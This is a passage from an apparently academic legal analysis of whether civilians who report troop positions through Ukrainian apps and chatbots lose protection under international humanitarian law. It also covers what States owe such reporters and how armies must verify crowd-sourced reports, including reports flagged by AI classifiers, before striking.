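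The causal link between a report and a strike is clearly direct when the strike follows within minutes. Schmitt and Biggerstaff reason that the link between an ePPO report and an interception is direct because a crew has so little time to engage a missile after someone spots it. The link is nearly as clear for the chatbot report that preceded an attack on a convoy by half an hour. The software in between plays the same role as the radio operator in the ICRC's example.

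If three hundred people report the same convoy and the system pools their reports, none of them is protected from attack just because the strike would have happened without their own report. The ICRC holds that one of several lookouts at an ambush "would certainly be taking a direct part", even if the others could have managed without him.

Reporters have a stronger argument that they were not participating directly in hostilities if no one was planning an operation. A villager who reports a fuel depot because the army may want to know about it one day is adding to the army's general knowledge, and the ICRC treats acts that merely build up a party's capacity to do harm as indirect participation. But it is not enough that no one had yet chosen a target. Loading bombs onto an aircraft for an attack counts as direct participation even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day and the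 crew will pick the target in flight.

The delay between a civilian's report and a strike helps show how closely the two are connected, but it does not settle the question. Hathaway and colleagues discuss Molfar, a Ukrainian company that located Russian units from social media posts. Ukraine struck one site two days after receiving the information and reportedly struck another about a month after. Hathaway and colleagues think a long gap weakens the connection, but they find it hard to call the connection weak when the strike comes within a day or two. By the ICRC's reasoning, a long gap does not by itself make the harm indirect, since a mine can lie in the ground for months and still harm its victim directly. If the army spent that month preparing an attack on the unit Molfar had found, the report is still closely connected to the strike, but if the report sat unread until someone found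 it in a search, the connection is weak. An investigator could find out which happened from a fusion system's logs. An enemy soldier deciding whether to shoot the reporter cannot see those logs, and has to judge by what the report was likely to lead to when it was sent.

Another possible defence is that no single message was likely to do harm, since the Security Service of Ukraine's figures show fewer than one effective hit per hundred messages. This defence fails for most fresh sightings of troops, because military harm includes more than hits. For example, a commander who knows where a convoy is can move his own men out of its way. The defence is stronger for a vague or day-old report.

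Work that only trains or tunes software is nearly always indirect participation in hostilities. The ICRC classes scientific research, weapons design and weapons production as indirect, and someone who labels pictures of lorries, or whose old photographs end up in a training set, is likewise helping to build a tool. The exception is work for one planned attack, just as training people for a predetermined hostile act counts as part of that act. Someone who labels pictures of one battery's decoys in the evening so that a drone can find the real launchers the next morning is probably taking a direct part in hostilities.

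The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* goes further. It counts acts that "effectively and substantially contribute" to an adversary's ability to fight, among others, as direct participation in hostilities, and it cites the view that the civilians who built the first atomic bomb were lawful targets. On that view, the chief designer of a targeting system might be a lawful target too, but a labeller paid a few cents per picture is much less likely to be one. Under the same manual, ordinary munitions workers remain protected if they work far from the fighting.

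In the cultural centre case, the woman took a direct part in hostilities while she was sending her report, because she gave a precise and current location to a system built to find targets. The four neighbours very likely did too. They falsely claimed to have seen the soldiers, but the soldiers were still in the building that evening, and the repeated reports made an attack on them more likely. The last two reports arrived when the site was already in the operator's queue, so their senders resemble the spare lookouts at the ambush.

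### Warnings, evidence and unwitting help

The woman also posted her report in the village group as a warning. Schmitt considered a similar act in the Lieber Institute's *Using Cellphones to Gather and Transmit Military Information, A Postscript* (2022). People in Syria used a system called Sentry to report military aircraft, and its software estimated each aircraft's path and set off sirens and messages so that those below could take shelter. Soldiers could read the warnings too, so Schmitt finds that the reports met the conditions on harm and causation. But Sentry's purpose was to protect civilians, so the reports lacked the belligerent nexus. A user who deliberately used it to alert an anti-aircraft battery would lose protection. By the same reasoning, the woman was participating when she wrote to the chatbot, but not when she sent the same words to her neighbours.

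Winther and Nilsson (2023), in *Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour?*, reach the same conclusion about warnings and extend it to people who report suspected war crimes. A man using e-Enemy, which accepts reports of both enemy forces and suspected war crimes, can therefore lose his protection from attack by photographing a tank, but not by photographing the damage it did to his neighbour's house. The two acts would look the same to a soldier watching from the end of the street.

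Civilians who do not know that they are helping an army usually keep their protection from attack. The ICRC gives the example of a driver who does not know the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. A person who is "totally unaware" of their role is not, in the ICRC's view, performing the hostile act in any meaningful sense, and attackers must still count them when weighing civilian harm.

Schmitt applies this to Premise Data, a company that paid people for small tasks such as taking photographs or noting the price of food. By 2019 it had about 600,000 contributors in 43 countries. According to the Wall Street Journal, it offered that year to help an American special operations task force in Afghanistan, including by covertly monitoring phone and Wi-Fi signals across a hundred square kilometres. The tasks would be worded so that contributors might not realise whom they were working for.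 Schmitt would treat contributors as participants if they knew or reasonably should have known, and as protected from attack if they had no reason to know.

Schmitt's test is stricter than the ICRC's. Suppose a company offers a man triple pay to photograph every bridge near a front line. He ought to wonder who the customer is, but if he never does, he probably keeps his protection under the ICRC's test and may lose it under Schmitt's. An attacker can rarely tell what he guessed, so in practice the rule on doubt should protect him under either test. The people described earlier who post a picture of their street for a relative, or send one to a man posing as a police officer, are easier cases because they have no indication that an army will receive it.

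### When protection ends and when it returns

Hathaway and colleagues describe a narrow reading of the words "for such time as" in Article 51(3), represented mainly by the ICRC, and a broad one, represented mainly by the US manual. Most governments and scholars fall somewhere in between. Supporters of the two readings largely agree that reporting can be direct participation. The Pentagon's examples include acting as a spotter and belonging to a ground observer corps. The two sides disagree about the reporter's legal status before and after the report.

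On the narrow reading, a civilian loses protection only during the act itself, preparations closely tied to it, and any journey to and from the place where they carry it out. Downloading an app in case it proves useful does not count, because it only creates a general ability to report. Protection returns as soon as the person has finished, without any formality, and is lost again if they begin another report. Critics call this a "revolving door". The ICRC defends it as deliberate, because a civilian's past acts do not reliably predict their future ones, and soldiers who attack based on such predictions will kill people by mistake. It accepts that this makes operations harder for the opposing army, but thinks armies must tolerate that as long as civilians take part only sporadically and without organisation.

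The broad reading extends the period in both directions for as long as a causal connection exists. Hathaway and colleagues warn that it could run from the day someone downloads a reporting app until the day they delete it. Since e-Enemy is part of the app through which most Ukrainians deal with their government, this would expose millions of people to attack who have never reported anything. That position is extreme, however, and even Schmitt and Biggerstaff, who favour the broad reading on other points, would count a download only in the rare case where someone downloads the app specifically to go out later on a spotting mission.

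They do reject the revolving door, which they call unworkable and without basis in law. In their view, a civilian who establishes a pattern of reporting is a lawful target from the start of the first report until they have unmistakably stopped, either by staying out of the fighting for an extended time or by an act of withdrawal. Under the US manual, anyone engaged in a pattern of acts likewise has no protection between them.

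It is unclear what would count as a pattern of reporting, or as stopping. Hathaway and colleagues ask whether two reports a year apart would be enough, and whether a person who gives up reporting has to delete the app. Schmitt and Biggerstaff say that participation ends when the civilian decides to give up altogether, but that the civilian bears the risk if the enemy doesn't realise it. They reason that the civilian had no right to join the fighting. This is hard on someone in an occupied village, because she can't tell the soldiers she has stopped without revealing that she used to send reports.

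Israel's Supreme Court took a middle position in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that a civilian who takes part in hostilities sporadically and then detaches himself regains protection from attack, but one who commits a chain of hostile acts with short rests in between does not regain it during the rests.

### One reporter's week

To see the difference in hours, suppose the woman in the cultural centre case had been reporting for a week and had installed the chatbot months earlier.

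On Tuesday morning at 08:00 she sees an armoured vehicle from her kitchen and spends four minutes reporting it. On Friday at 14:00 she walks to the bridge to see what is crossing, spends five minutes reporting two tanks, and is home by 15:30. On Monday she spends six minutes reporting the soldiers at the cultural centre. The rest of the time she works, cooks and sleeps. The week from the start of Tuesday to the end of Monday has 168 hours.

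| Reading | Period that counts | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, reports only | From opening the chatbot to sending each report | 15 minutes |
| Narrow, with the trip to the bridge | The reports from home, plus the whole of Friday's outing | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Broad, with a pattern from the second report | Tuesday's report, then everything from Friday at 14:00 | About 82 hours |
| Broad, with the pattern dated back to the first report | Everything from Tuesday at 08:00 | 160 hours |
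| Broadest, counting possession of the app | The whole week | 168 hours |

Hathaway and colleagues apply the narrow reading to app users, which gives the result in the top row. The ICRC's rule about journeys supports the second row, because she went to the bridge to report. Schmitt and Biggerstaff's approach leads to the fourth row, though an enemy could not recognise a pattern until one had formed. Under the Israeli court's test, three reports in a week with ordinary life in between look sporadic, so the result would probably be close to the second row.

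The following morning she learns that the strike has killed eleven displaced people, and she decides never to send another report. The readings also differ on whether she may then be attacked. On the narrow reading, her decision does not change her legal status, because she has been protected since she finished on Monday. On the broad reading, she is no longer participating, but a soldier who knows about her three reports and not about her decision may still lawfully shoot her in her garden on Thursday.

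### Do app users take a direct part?

Published opinions on whether these reporters participate directly in hostilities range from "plainly" to "only exceptionally". Hathaway and colleagues are the most definite, finding that users of e-Enemy and users of ePPO both qualify on either reading. Schmitt and Biggerstaff, who wrote only about ePPO, find that someone who is using it, or actively looking for missiles to report, meets all three conditions. Their overall answer is still "sometimes", because the period of participation is so hard to determine. Winther and Nilsson think that reporting through e-Enemy may amount to direct participation. They are least sure about causation, which they think depends on how the information travels.

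By contrast, DeGroote (2025), in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, holds that civilians who provide information through such apps participate directly in hostilities only in exceptional circumstances. He does not argue for this view there, since his subject is what the State owes these civilians. The best argument for it is probably the one about pooled reports. Many e-Enemy users describe something fixed, such as a strongpoint, and cannot know whether anyone will plan an attack on it. If most reports enter an archive and stay there, most of them resemble general intelligence, which the ICRC and the judges in Strugar's case both treat as indirect participation.

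This argument is much weaker for ePPO, because a report about a missile is useful only for the next few minutes. For e-Enemy, its strength depends on facts Ukraine has not published, chiefly what share of reports leads to an attack and how soon. A user who reports a moving column, or troops who have just entered a building, very likely takes a direct part in hostilities, but one who reports a trench that has been there since spring probably does not, unless an attack on it is already being prepared. DeGroote's "exceptional" therefore seems too generous to reporters, and "plainly" is too sweeping for an app that accepts so many kinds of information.

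### Whether soldiers can apply the narrow reading

In *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, McDonald (2025) calls the narrow reading "entirely impracticable" because soldiers do not know how the enemy processes a civilian's message and can hardly time a shot to the second someone presses a button. He argues that, in practice, the reading protects civilians from attack even while they are directly helping to kill the soldiers in front of them.

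McDonald is right that this reading would seldom allow an attack. In the week above, soldiers would have had only fifteen minutes, split across three periods, to attack the woman while she had the chatbot open. But he describes the most extreme version of the reading, in which a civilian loses protection for only a second or so. The ICRC also counts the time spent searching for a target and travelling to and from the observation post, so on Friday the soldiers would have had an hour and a half.

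A rule that seldom allows an attack can still be easy to follow. A soldier can understand an instruction not to fire at civilians unless they appear to be reporting at that moment. A man on a roof meets that condition if he points his phone at a platoon after each shell lands and types while the next one lands closer. In other cases, soldiers can move, jam the network, search people and take their phones, or detain them. The ICRC still allows force against civilians between acts of participation if it meets the standards of law enforcement or self-defence.

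The broad reading is easier to apply in one respect, because a soldier with good evidence of a person's earlier reports does not have to catch them in the act. He still has to identify the right person and judge whether there is a pattern and whether it has ended. McDonald finds a more expansive approach "equally troubling", since it is hard to state a principle that covers digital informants but not the huge number of people who merely use the internet. His objection shows that soldiers must accept more danger under the narrow reading. The ICRC would reply that the broad reading moves this danger to the far larger number of people who hold phones for other reasons.

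### Whether reporters are morally liable to attack

The law may allow an attack on a reporter who has done nothing to deserve one. Peperkamp compares three philosophers' answers to this problem. Michael Walzer holds that soldiers on both sides are morally equal whatever the justice of their cause, and that civilians may be attacked too when they supply what soldiers need to fight, which includes weapons but not food. Peperkamp places users of apps like ePPO with the weapons makers, so on this view they lose their immunity while using the apps. Walzer's view protects civilians less than the law does in this respect, since the ICRC treats munitions workers as immune from direct attack.

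Jeff McMahan denies that the two sides are equal. He argues that people who defend themselves against unjust aggression do not give up their right to life by doing so, just as someone fighting off a burglar does not. On this view, Ukrainians who report Russian troops would not be liable to attack, but a Russian who uses the Radar app to report a Ukrainian drone on its way to an ammunition depot could be, because that person is helping the aggressor.

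Cécile Fabre thinks most civilians who take part contribute too little to become liable to lethal attack, even if what they do is warlike. Her view would also protect the Russian in most cases. Peperkamp develops the idea into a sliding scale on which a minor contribution justifies a minor response, such as confiscating the phone, and only a direct and significant contribution justifies killing.

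Soldiers can hardly measure how much a single report mattered, but the scale is useful to a commander writing orders. If soldiers can stop a reporter by taking the phone, they have a strong moral reason to do so, even where the law would let them shoot. Peperkamp does not want to replace the legal rules with McMahan's. Almost every army believes its own war is just, so a rule that gave more protection to the just side would soon protect nobody. She concludes that States should be very cautious about recruiting civilians in this way. What States owe to the civilians they do recruit is a separate question.

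### Capture, and the killing of people with phones

IHL does not forbid civilians to take a direct part in hostilities, so the woman broke none of its rules by accurately reporting soldiers. (Whether a reporter can share guilt for an unlawful strike is a separate question.) But she has no combatant immunity. The enemy cannot try a captured soldier merely for having fought, although it may prosecute a captured reporter under its own national law, as Winther and Nilsson point out.

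Lawyers disagree about what protects civilians who are detained after taking part in hostilities. One view, broadly shared by the United States, is that they are not prisoners of war and that the Fourth Geneva Convention, which covers civilians, protects them only in occupied territory. Elsewhere they would have only the minimum guarantees in Article 75 of Additional Protocol I. The ICRC and many other experts, including Schmitt, think the Convention still covers them. The woman in the cultural centre case lives in an occupied village, so the Convention should protect her on either view.

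No reading of the law allows soldiers to execute a reporter they have caught. Hathaway and colleagues report that Russian troops in the Ukrainian village of Motyzhyn executed Hennadiy Merchynskyi after finding pictures of their tanks on his phone. Whether he had sent the pictures to anyone makes no difference, because soldiers who can search a person's phone have that person in their power. The pictures could at most have justified detaining and trying him.

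In Ukraine's first war crimes trial after the full-scale invasion, a court convicted a Russian sergeant, Vadim Shishimarin, of shooting Oleksandr Shelipov, a civilian who was not in custody and was talking on his phone. According to DeGroote, Shishimarin suspected Shelipov of reporting his position. If Shelipov had been doing so, and Shishimarin had had good grounds to think so, lawyers could have argued about whether Shelipov was directly participating in hostilities. Seeing someone talking on a phone is not good grounds, because people in a war often call their families.

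Other soldiers may have had orders that did not require suspicion. A Russian defector who had been in Bucha told CNN that his unit had a direct command to murder anyone who passed on its position. He added, "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them." Winther and Nilsson, who quote him, mention the possibility that the Russian authorities planted the story to excuse what happened there. The story would not excuse the killings legally. Winther and Nilsson conclude that attacking civilians on a general presumption that anyone with a phone is participating violates IHL and may be a war crime. They also observe that the more civilians report, the harder it becomes to convict soldiers of deliberately attacking civilians, since any defendant can say that he took the victim for a spotter.

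### Doubt, and the enemy's own software

The presumption of civilian status in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I concerns doubt about whether someone is a civilian, but the ICRC also applies it to doubt about whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. Schmitt agrees that the presumption covers participation but considers it rebuttable. He thinks the amount of doubt that rules out an attack depends on the circumstances, including how much military advantage is at stake. The Pentagon used to deny that any such legal presumption existed. Hathaway and colleagues report that since 2023 its manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

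All of these positions require evidence, though not certainty, about the particular person, and the narrow reading also requires evidence about the particular moment. Shells that land closer each time someone on a roof lifts a phone are such evidence, as is an intercepted message that matches where the person is standing. Holding a phone, having a government app installed, or being in a district where many people are known to report does not count as such evidence.

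McDonald expects the problem to become more serious as armies build such distinctions into AI targeting systems, though he gives no example of a system that treats phone use as hostile. Even an accurate system would mostly flag the wrong people if few phone users were reporters. Suppose it monitors a town where 10,000 phones are in use and 20 of them are sending reports to the enemy. If it detects 90 per cent of the reporters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 18 reporters and about 200 other people. About eleven of every twelve people on its list will have sent no reports.

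An officer who knew these figures would have to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, because the flagged person is probably uploading a video for relatives or renewing a passport. The broad reading makes a mistaken flag more dangerous, since an army that accepts that reading could keep the flag on file, add a second mistaken one a week later, and call the two a pattern.

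## Deciding what a State owes the civilians it asks to report

The woman in the cultural centre case sent her report because her government had built a chatbot and asked people to use it. While she was typing, the soldiers across the road could lawfully have shot her. If the chatbot never told her this, her government led her to unknowingly give up a legal protection, and lawyers disagree about whether IHL allows a State to do that.

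### Why most lawyers think a State may ask

*Will the centre hold?* (Mačák, 2023) sums up the dominant position in the ICRC's words, that IHL "neither prohibits nor privileges civilian direct participation in hostilities". No international criminal tribunal's statute has made such participation a crime. The Paris Declaration of 1856, which abolished privateering (the licensing of private ships to attack enemy vessels), is probably the only treaty that bans drawing civilians into war. Most lawyers reason that if civilians may report, a government may ask them to.

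This inference has a gap, because a State owes people duties that they do not owe themselves. A man may choose to walk across a minefield, but a government that sends him across has probably wronged him. Colombia's Constitutional Court thought that IHL contains such a duty. It ruled that a party may not involve the population in an armed conflict, since this makes the population an actor in the conflict and exposes it to attack (Radončić and Stanley-Ryan 2024, *Pro patria mori*). Few courts or governments have gone that far. Scholars who agree with the ruling have looked for the duty in four places.

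### Four arguments against asking

In a 2013 book on private military companies, Lindsey Cameron and Vincent Chetail argue that a State that lets civilians take on combat functions endangers its own people and so violates its obligation to uphold the principle of distinction. Mačák calls this a powerful argument but doubts that the obligation exists in such a general form. He is right about the text of article 48, which requires States to distinguish civilians from combatants. A ministry that launches a chatbot has not failed to do that. The danger Cameron and Chetail describe is still real, since soldiers who cannot tell who is reporting may start treating everyone as a reporter, but a rule about protecting civilians addresses it better than a rule about distinguishing them from combatants.

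Article 57(1) looks like such a rule. It requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations, and Mačák thinks exposing civilians to a loss of protection is hardly compatible with it. It very probably protects a State's own civilians, since it covers military operations in general and does not specify whose civilians it means. The article's heading, "Precautions in attack", could suggest that only the enemy's civilians are covered. Dan Maurer, a US Army lawyer, also reads the paragraph as covering a State's own civilians in the Lieber Institute's *A State's Legal Duty to Warn its own Civilians* (2023). He thinks the more detailed duties later in the article cover only people whom an attack might harm incidentally, while the first paragraph is general.

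The duty of constant care is harder to define. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, describes it as a duty to stay sensitive to the effects of one's activities on civilians and to avoid unnecessary effects. So a ministry probably violates the article if it asks villagers to photograph a tank that its own drone is already tracking, because it exposes them to danger unnecessarily. It probably does not violate the article if it has no other way to find the tank.

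Article 58 requires each party to protect civilians under its control against the dangers of military operations, "to the maximum extent feasible". This duty plainly covers a State's own people. The ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Maurer quotes, describes measures that every Power must take in its own territory in favour of its nationals. In response to the usual objection that people who take a direct part in hostilities lose this protection, Mačák accepts that they lose it while they are taking part, but points out that the State still owes it to them beforehand, when it invites them to report. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan add that the invitation also endangers people whose reports fall short of direct participation, because they may walk closer to the soldiers to get a better look.

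This is the best of the four arguments, but it does not amount to a ban. Much depends on what is feasible for a country under invasion, and some reporting serves the article's aim, since a missile that ePPO users help to bring down might otherwise have hit a block of flats. The words "under its control" are also a problem, because the woman lives in a village that the enemy controls. On a literal reading, her government owes her nothing under article 58, although she is in far more danger than someone using an app in the capital. The commentary's reference to a State's own territory supports a more generous reading. The duty of constant care has no such restriction, so it is the safer basis for protecting people under occupation.

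The fourth argument relies on article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires States to respect and "ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICRC interprets this as including a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable violations. DeGroote argues that reporting apps make violations more likely because they make it harder for soldiers to tell who is participating in hostilities. Radončić and Stanley-Ryan answer the objection that it would be strange to require a State to make the war easier for its invader. They reply that IHL already does so when it requires soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians. This shows that such a duty is possible, but not that States have accepted it.

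The argument is weakest where the foreseeable violation would be the enemy's own choice. Soldiers who kill a man just for holding a phone have committed a crime, whatever app his government has released. ICRC's *The shifting battlefield* (2025) says that the growing complexity of war must not become a pretext for breaking the law. If predictable crimes made an app unlawful, an army could force its opponent to withdraw the app by committing them. The duty is stronger when the reporters themselves might cause a violation. A State that collects reports from thousands of untrained people should at least tell them not to settle a quarrel by reporting a neighbour's house as a barracks. Hathaway and colleagues think it must also investigate and prosecute those who break the rules while working on its behalf.

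A State may therefore invite reports, but the duty of constant care and article 58 limit how it does so. It could avoid much of the problem by enlisting reporters in its armed forces, which would make them combatants. That might work for a few hundred trained observers, but it would not suit hundreds of thousands of app users, or a villager who would then have to distinguish herself from civilians in front of the occupying army.

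### The duty to warn

Maurer concedes that no treaty expressly requires a State to warn its own civilians that they may lose protection. He derives a duty to warn from articles 57 and 58 and from the obligation to spread knowledge of IHL. In his view, the duty arises whenever a State intentionally gives civilians the means to harm the enemy's forces or encourages them to use such means. Hathaway and colleagues agree and call a warning the minimum.

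The obligation to spread knowledge adds little, because the Conventions require States to teach civilians only "if possible". The two articles on precautions are enough. A notice on a screen costs almost nothing, so a government can hardly call it unfeasible. Maurer also asks why Ukraine should not have to warn a nurse who uses ePPO inside a hospital, when Russia would have to give a warning before attacking the hospital. This comparison is less convincing, because the rule about hospitals exists mainly to protect patients.

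A government may fear that a warning would deter people from reporting. Maurer doubts that it would deter many Ukrainians and thinks the effect is legally irrelevant anyway. The second claim goes slightly too far, because lawyers usually consider military needs when deciding what is feasible. But a State that can get reports only by keeping people ignorant of the danger has a weak claim to be taking constant care of them.

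Human rights law supports the same duty. Mačák argues that a State can violate the right to life by exposing people to a real and imminent danger, even if someone else would do the killing. His clearest example of a violation is a State that asks unwitting civilians in the middle of the fighting to send the intelligence needed for an immediate attack. By contrast, he compares civilians who report with volunteer firefighters, whom a State may ask for help if it gives them accurate information about the fire and takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

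Maurer drafted a one-sentence warning that the app may make users direct participants in hostilities and remove their protection from armed attack. Few people would know what direct participation means. DeGroote would explain when using the app counts as direct participation and add that even holding a phone near soldiers is dangerous. Hathaway and colleagues would also mention arrest and prosecution. For the woman in the village, a useful warning would say that soldiers may lawfully shoot at her while she is sending a report, that they may put her on trial if they catch her, and that some occupying soldiers have tortured or killed people for doing less than that.

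The ICRC has published guidance on civilians' digital involvement in war, but most of it concerns hackers. Its eight rules for civilian hackers, issued in 2023, prohibit attacks on civilian objects, among other things, and it has urged States to pass and enforce laws on the subject. An advisory board it set up recommended that technology companies keep military data and communications separate from civilian ones as far as feasible. Hathaway and colleagues object that this guidance does little for the participants. The ICRC acknowledges that hackers endanger themselves and those close to them, but it offers no specific advice on what to do about it. Mačák, an ICRC legal adviser writing in his own name, goes further and wants States to involve civilians as little as possible and to prefer kinds of help that do not amount to direct participation.

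### What the apps told their users

Hathaway and colleagues found that Ukraine's official announcements of e-Enemy and ePPO contained no specific warning about direct participation in hostilities. They see the advice that people in Crimea delete their messages as an implicit admission that reporting was dangerous. Russia's warning to Radar users about false reports protects the army from bad information but does not protect people who send accurate reports.

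Later Ukrainian advice is more open about the risks of reporting. Dovidka.info's *How to hide traces of transmitting data about the enemy* tells readers to weigh the risk before they use a chatbot, because nobody can guarantee that they will remove every trace. It recommends a separate phone and number, and it warns against blocking the bot afterwards, since soldiers can find it in Telegram's list of blocked users. Another page on Dovidka.info says not to activate a chatbot at all if using it could harm you. The advice doesn't mention that the reporter may become a lawful target. For someone in an occupied village, this omission probably matters less than leaving out the risk of a phone search would, because a patrol is more likely to search her phone than a soldier is to shoot her while she is a lawful target. She still needs both warnings inside the chatbot before she types anything.

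### Designing an app that protects reporters

A warning about the risks of reporting is of limited use to a civilian whose name later leaks. Many of those risks depend on choices that engineers and officials make before the first report arrives.

Ukraine put e-Enemy inside Diia, its general government app. Gulsana Mamediieva, an official at the digital ministry, said of reporting Russian troops in a War on the Rocks interview, "We really urge citizens to do it." DeGroote thinks putting e-Enemy in Diia clearly violates the duty to separate military objectives from civilian ones. The reporting function is a military objective, so Russia could lawfully attack it, and an attack might also disable the civilian services. McDonald is concerned that people find it harder to stay neutral if they cannot use government services without also having a reporting tool.

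DeGroote points to ePPO as proof that Ukraine could have built a separate app. Hathaway and colleagues say that ePPO is on Diia as well, but both accounts can be right if users download ePPO separately and then log in through Diia, which is roughly how Maurer describes it. DeGroote's "clearly" still seems too strong without knowing whether reporting and government services share servers. A separate app also creates a risk for the reporter. A soldier who finds Diia on a phone learns only that its owner has dealt with the Ukrainian state, but an app used only to report the enemy strongly suggests that its owner is an informant. Separation is the better choice for people in government-held territory, but neither design is safe for people under occupation.

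Verifying the identity of people who report helps keep out hoaxes, but it creates a list of people the enemy would like to find. In 2022, personal information leaked from the driving licence database on Diia. Hathaway and colleagues cite a warning in *The Economist* that a similar leak from the reporting apps could be "a death sentence" for informants. Full anonymity avoids creating such a list, but it also prevents the State from questioning people about their reports.

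The login service could verify reporters without identifying them to the army, by confirming that each user is real and passing on only a random number. Officers could send questions to that number, and the fusion system could still count how many different people had reported a site. Only the login service would know the names, and it could delete the link between name and number after a few weeks. That would make it harder for investigators who might later want to question the reporter about a bad strike, but keeping the text, time and place of each report without the name would preserve most of what they need.

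Evidence of war crimes needs different treatment because a court may want to hear a witness years later, while a report about a convoy is useless to a gunner by the evening. Ukraine's tools send both kinds of material to one central database set up by the Prosecutor General's office, so a woman who photographs her neighbour's body is named in the same system as people who help to aim artillery. Separate forms and databases would let her testify without seeming to take part in the fighting, and each database could have its own deletion rule. Some photographs would belong in both, but the app could ask her before sharing one with the army.

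Children need the strictest limits. States must do everything feasible to keep children under 15 from taking a direct part in hostilities, and the African Charter on the Rights and Welfare of the Child raises the age to 18. Mačák warns that children may see a reporting app as another game, and recommends age restrictions. According to Maurer, the government login that leads to ePPO requires users to be 18. That is a much better check than asking users their age, since a child can easily lie, but it will not stop a child from using a parent's phone.

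Relying on a commercial messaging service adds a danger that officials cannot fully control. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, has said that it bans bots that collect coordinates for strikes, Fornusek reports in the Kyiv Independent. If an official bot disappears, people will search for it and may find an impostor. Detector Media's *Eight fake chats copying the official "Main Intelligence Bot"* describes fakes that copied the name and appearance of Ukrainian military intelligence's bot to obtain confidential information, especially from people in occupied territory. A civilian there could follow all the safety advice and still send an accurate report to the wrong side.

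### The Yellow Ribbon chatbot

Yellow Ribbon, a Ukrainian non-violent resistance movement, recruits people in the occupied territories through a Telegram bot. In April 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *Investigation* described how the newspaper signed up as a volunteer in 13 minutes. The bot asked where the volunteer lived and whether they were over 18, gave some basic advice about Telegram, and said not to worry if they had no second phone. It then offered nearly 4,500 words of further safety instructions, which were optional. The tasks included photographing a Ukrainian passport against the city, playing Ukrainian songs in public and reporting the positions of Russian troops. The bot gave no further warning when the volunteer chose one of the riskier tasks.

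The troop-reporting task made the bot part of a possible targeting chain, although the movement called itself non-violent. Asking for such reports in the occupied territories was also especially risky. Andrei Soldatov, a journalist who studies Russia's security services, told the paper that the services monitor phone traffic more heavily there than in Russia. They could see that a phone had contacted the bot even if they could not read the messages.

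Canada and Britain had funded a programme supporting the movement through IN2, a British communications company based in Dubai. A consultant on the programme said that playing Ukrainian music in public would be "suicidal" and denied that the bot told people to do it, but the bot's instructions did include that task. If someone that close to the programme did not know what the tasks were, the volunteers had little reason to trust that anyone had assessed the danger.

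People connected with the movement suffered. A court in occupied Sevastopol sentenced Ksenia Svetlishina to more than five years in prison for activities with Yellow Ribbon, later increased to more than thirteen. In December 2022 the movement's spokesman said that at least 30 participants had been arrested "or something along those lines" and that some had been killed. He and the movement now say the figure referred to all the detentions of Ukrainians they knew of. Yellow Ribbon says it has recorded no prosecution, torture or death among its activists, which is hard to reconcile with Svetlishina's sentence. IN2 and its consultants deny that their work caused harm or that they were responsible for activists' safety. IN2 also cited an investigation by the human rights group Truth Hounds, but the group told the paper that it had done only a limited review of two cases and that this did not show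 that nobody had been harmed.

The evidence for arrests is much stronger than the evidence for deaths, which rests mostly on the spokesman's early statements and a military dossier that the newspaper could not fully verify. None of the cases described in detail clearly involves someone caught after reporting troops through the bot. That does not make the task safe, since Russian officers traced one photographer through street cameras, even though the paper describes photographs as among the safest tasks on the list.

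Yellow Ribbon is not a State, so the duties in articles 57 and 58 do not bind it as they bind Ukraine. But the National Resistance Center's *The Yellow Ribbon movement presented a new chatbot*, a page on an official Ukrainian site, had promoted an updated bot as making activists safer and more anonymous. A government that recommends someone else's chatbot to people under occupation should first sign up and see what the bot asks users to do. The organisers could also have easily avoided their failure, because they had already written detailed safety instructions but let people choose a task without reading them. After the investigation, the bot issued only safety instructions while the movement prepared to "completely reformat" it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Yellow Ribbon to 'completely reformat' flawed chatbot following Kyiv Independent investigation*.

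### Whether people may choose the risk

In the same announcement, Yellow Ribbon said that the risk to Ukrainians comes from Russian occupation, repression and terror, not from resistance. The occupiers are to blame for torture, but that doesn't excuse a recruiter for leaving out the danger. A better reply is that an invaded people may decide for themselves what to risk. Hathaway and colleagues accept that informed civilians may reasonably think the apps are worth the danger, and that reporting gives people who feel helpless something to do. Sievil Veliyeva, the photographer who was discovered through the cameras, still supports Yellow Ribbon.

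According to Mačák, if a State fully informs people and they go ahead anyway, it is harder to argue that the State has violated their right to life. But Radončić and Stanley-Ryan note that in a 2005 case about Palestinians who helped the Israeli army, Israel's Supreme Court gave limited weight to a civilian's agreement to enter a zone of hostilities. The ruling does not transfer directly, because an occupying army can put more pressure on residents than their own government can from the other side of the front, but it is still a reason to ask how free the choice was.

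The woman could make an informed choice only if she knew before she started that the army might use her report to attack the building, that she could lose her protection while sending it, and that neither she nor the government could hide every trace. She would need to be able to refuse without losing access to her pension or passport. She would also need a way to correct or withdraw a report, which her chatbot lacked, because soldiers may leave a barracks after she reports it and her consent would not cover an attack on whoever moves in next.

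Even then, she could accept the risk only for herself. An attack on her might also harm the people around her, and a general appeal for reports can make every villager with a phone a suspect. Her neighbours have not agreed to these risks, and a disclaimer on her screen does not warn them. Her government can reduce their danger only by requesting fewer reports. It could stop requesting them from villages that its drones can already see, or from places where it cannot act on the reports.

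## Checking whether reports and classifier outputs justify a strike

An army that collects reports from civilians also has duties to the people at the places those civilians report. Before attacking the cultural centre, the army had to do everything feasible to verify that soldiers were using it. The approving officer believed that five civilians had reported a barracks there and that a photograph had confirmed it. An investigator has to work out how strong that evidence was, and whether anyone could have found this out before the strike.

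### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it said it understood the word to mean "practicable or practically possible", taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Soldiers under fire from a building may have only seconds to look at it, but the army in the cultural centre case had far more time. The site had been in the operator's queue for fifteen hours, nobody was shooting from it, and a drone was available to watch it. The operator could have opened the reports, the officer could have asked when anyone had last seen the soldiers, and the crew could have watched the door for another half hour. The attack therefore almost certainly breached the duty to verify.

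If doubt remains after the feasible checks, the army must presume that a person is a civilian (article 50) and that a building such as a village cultural centre is not in military use (article 52). So the army needed evidence that soldiers were using the hall.

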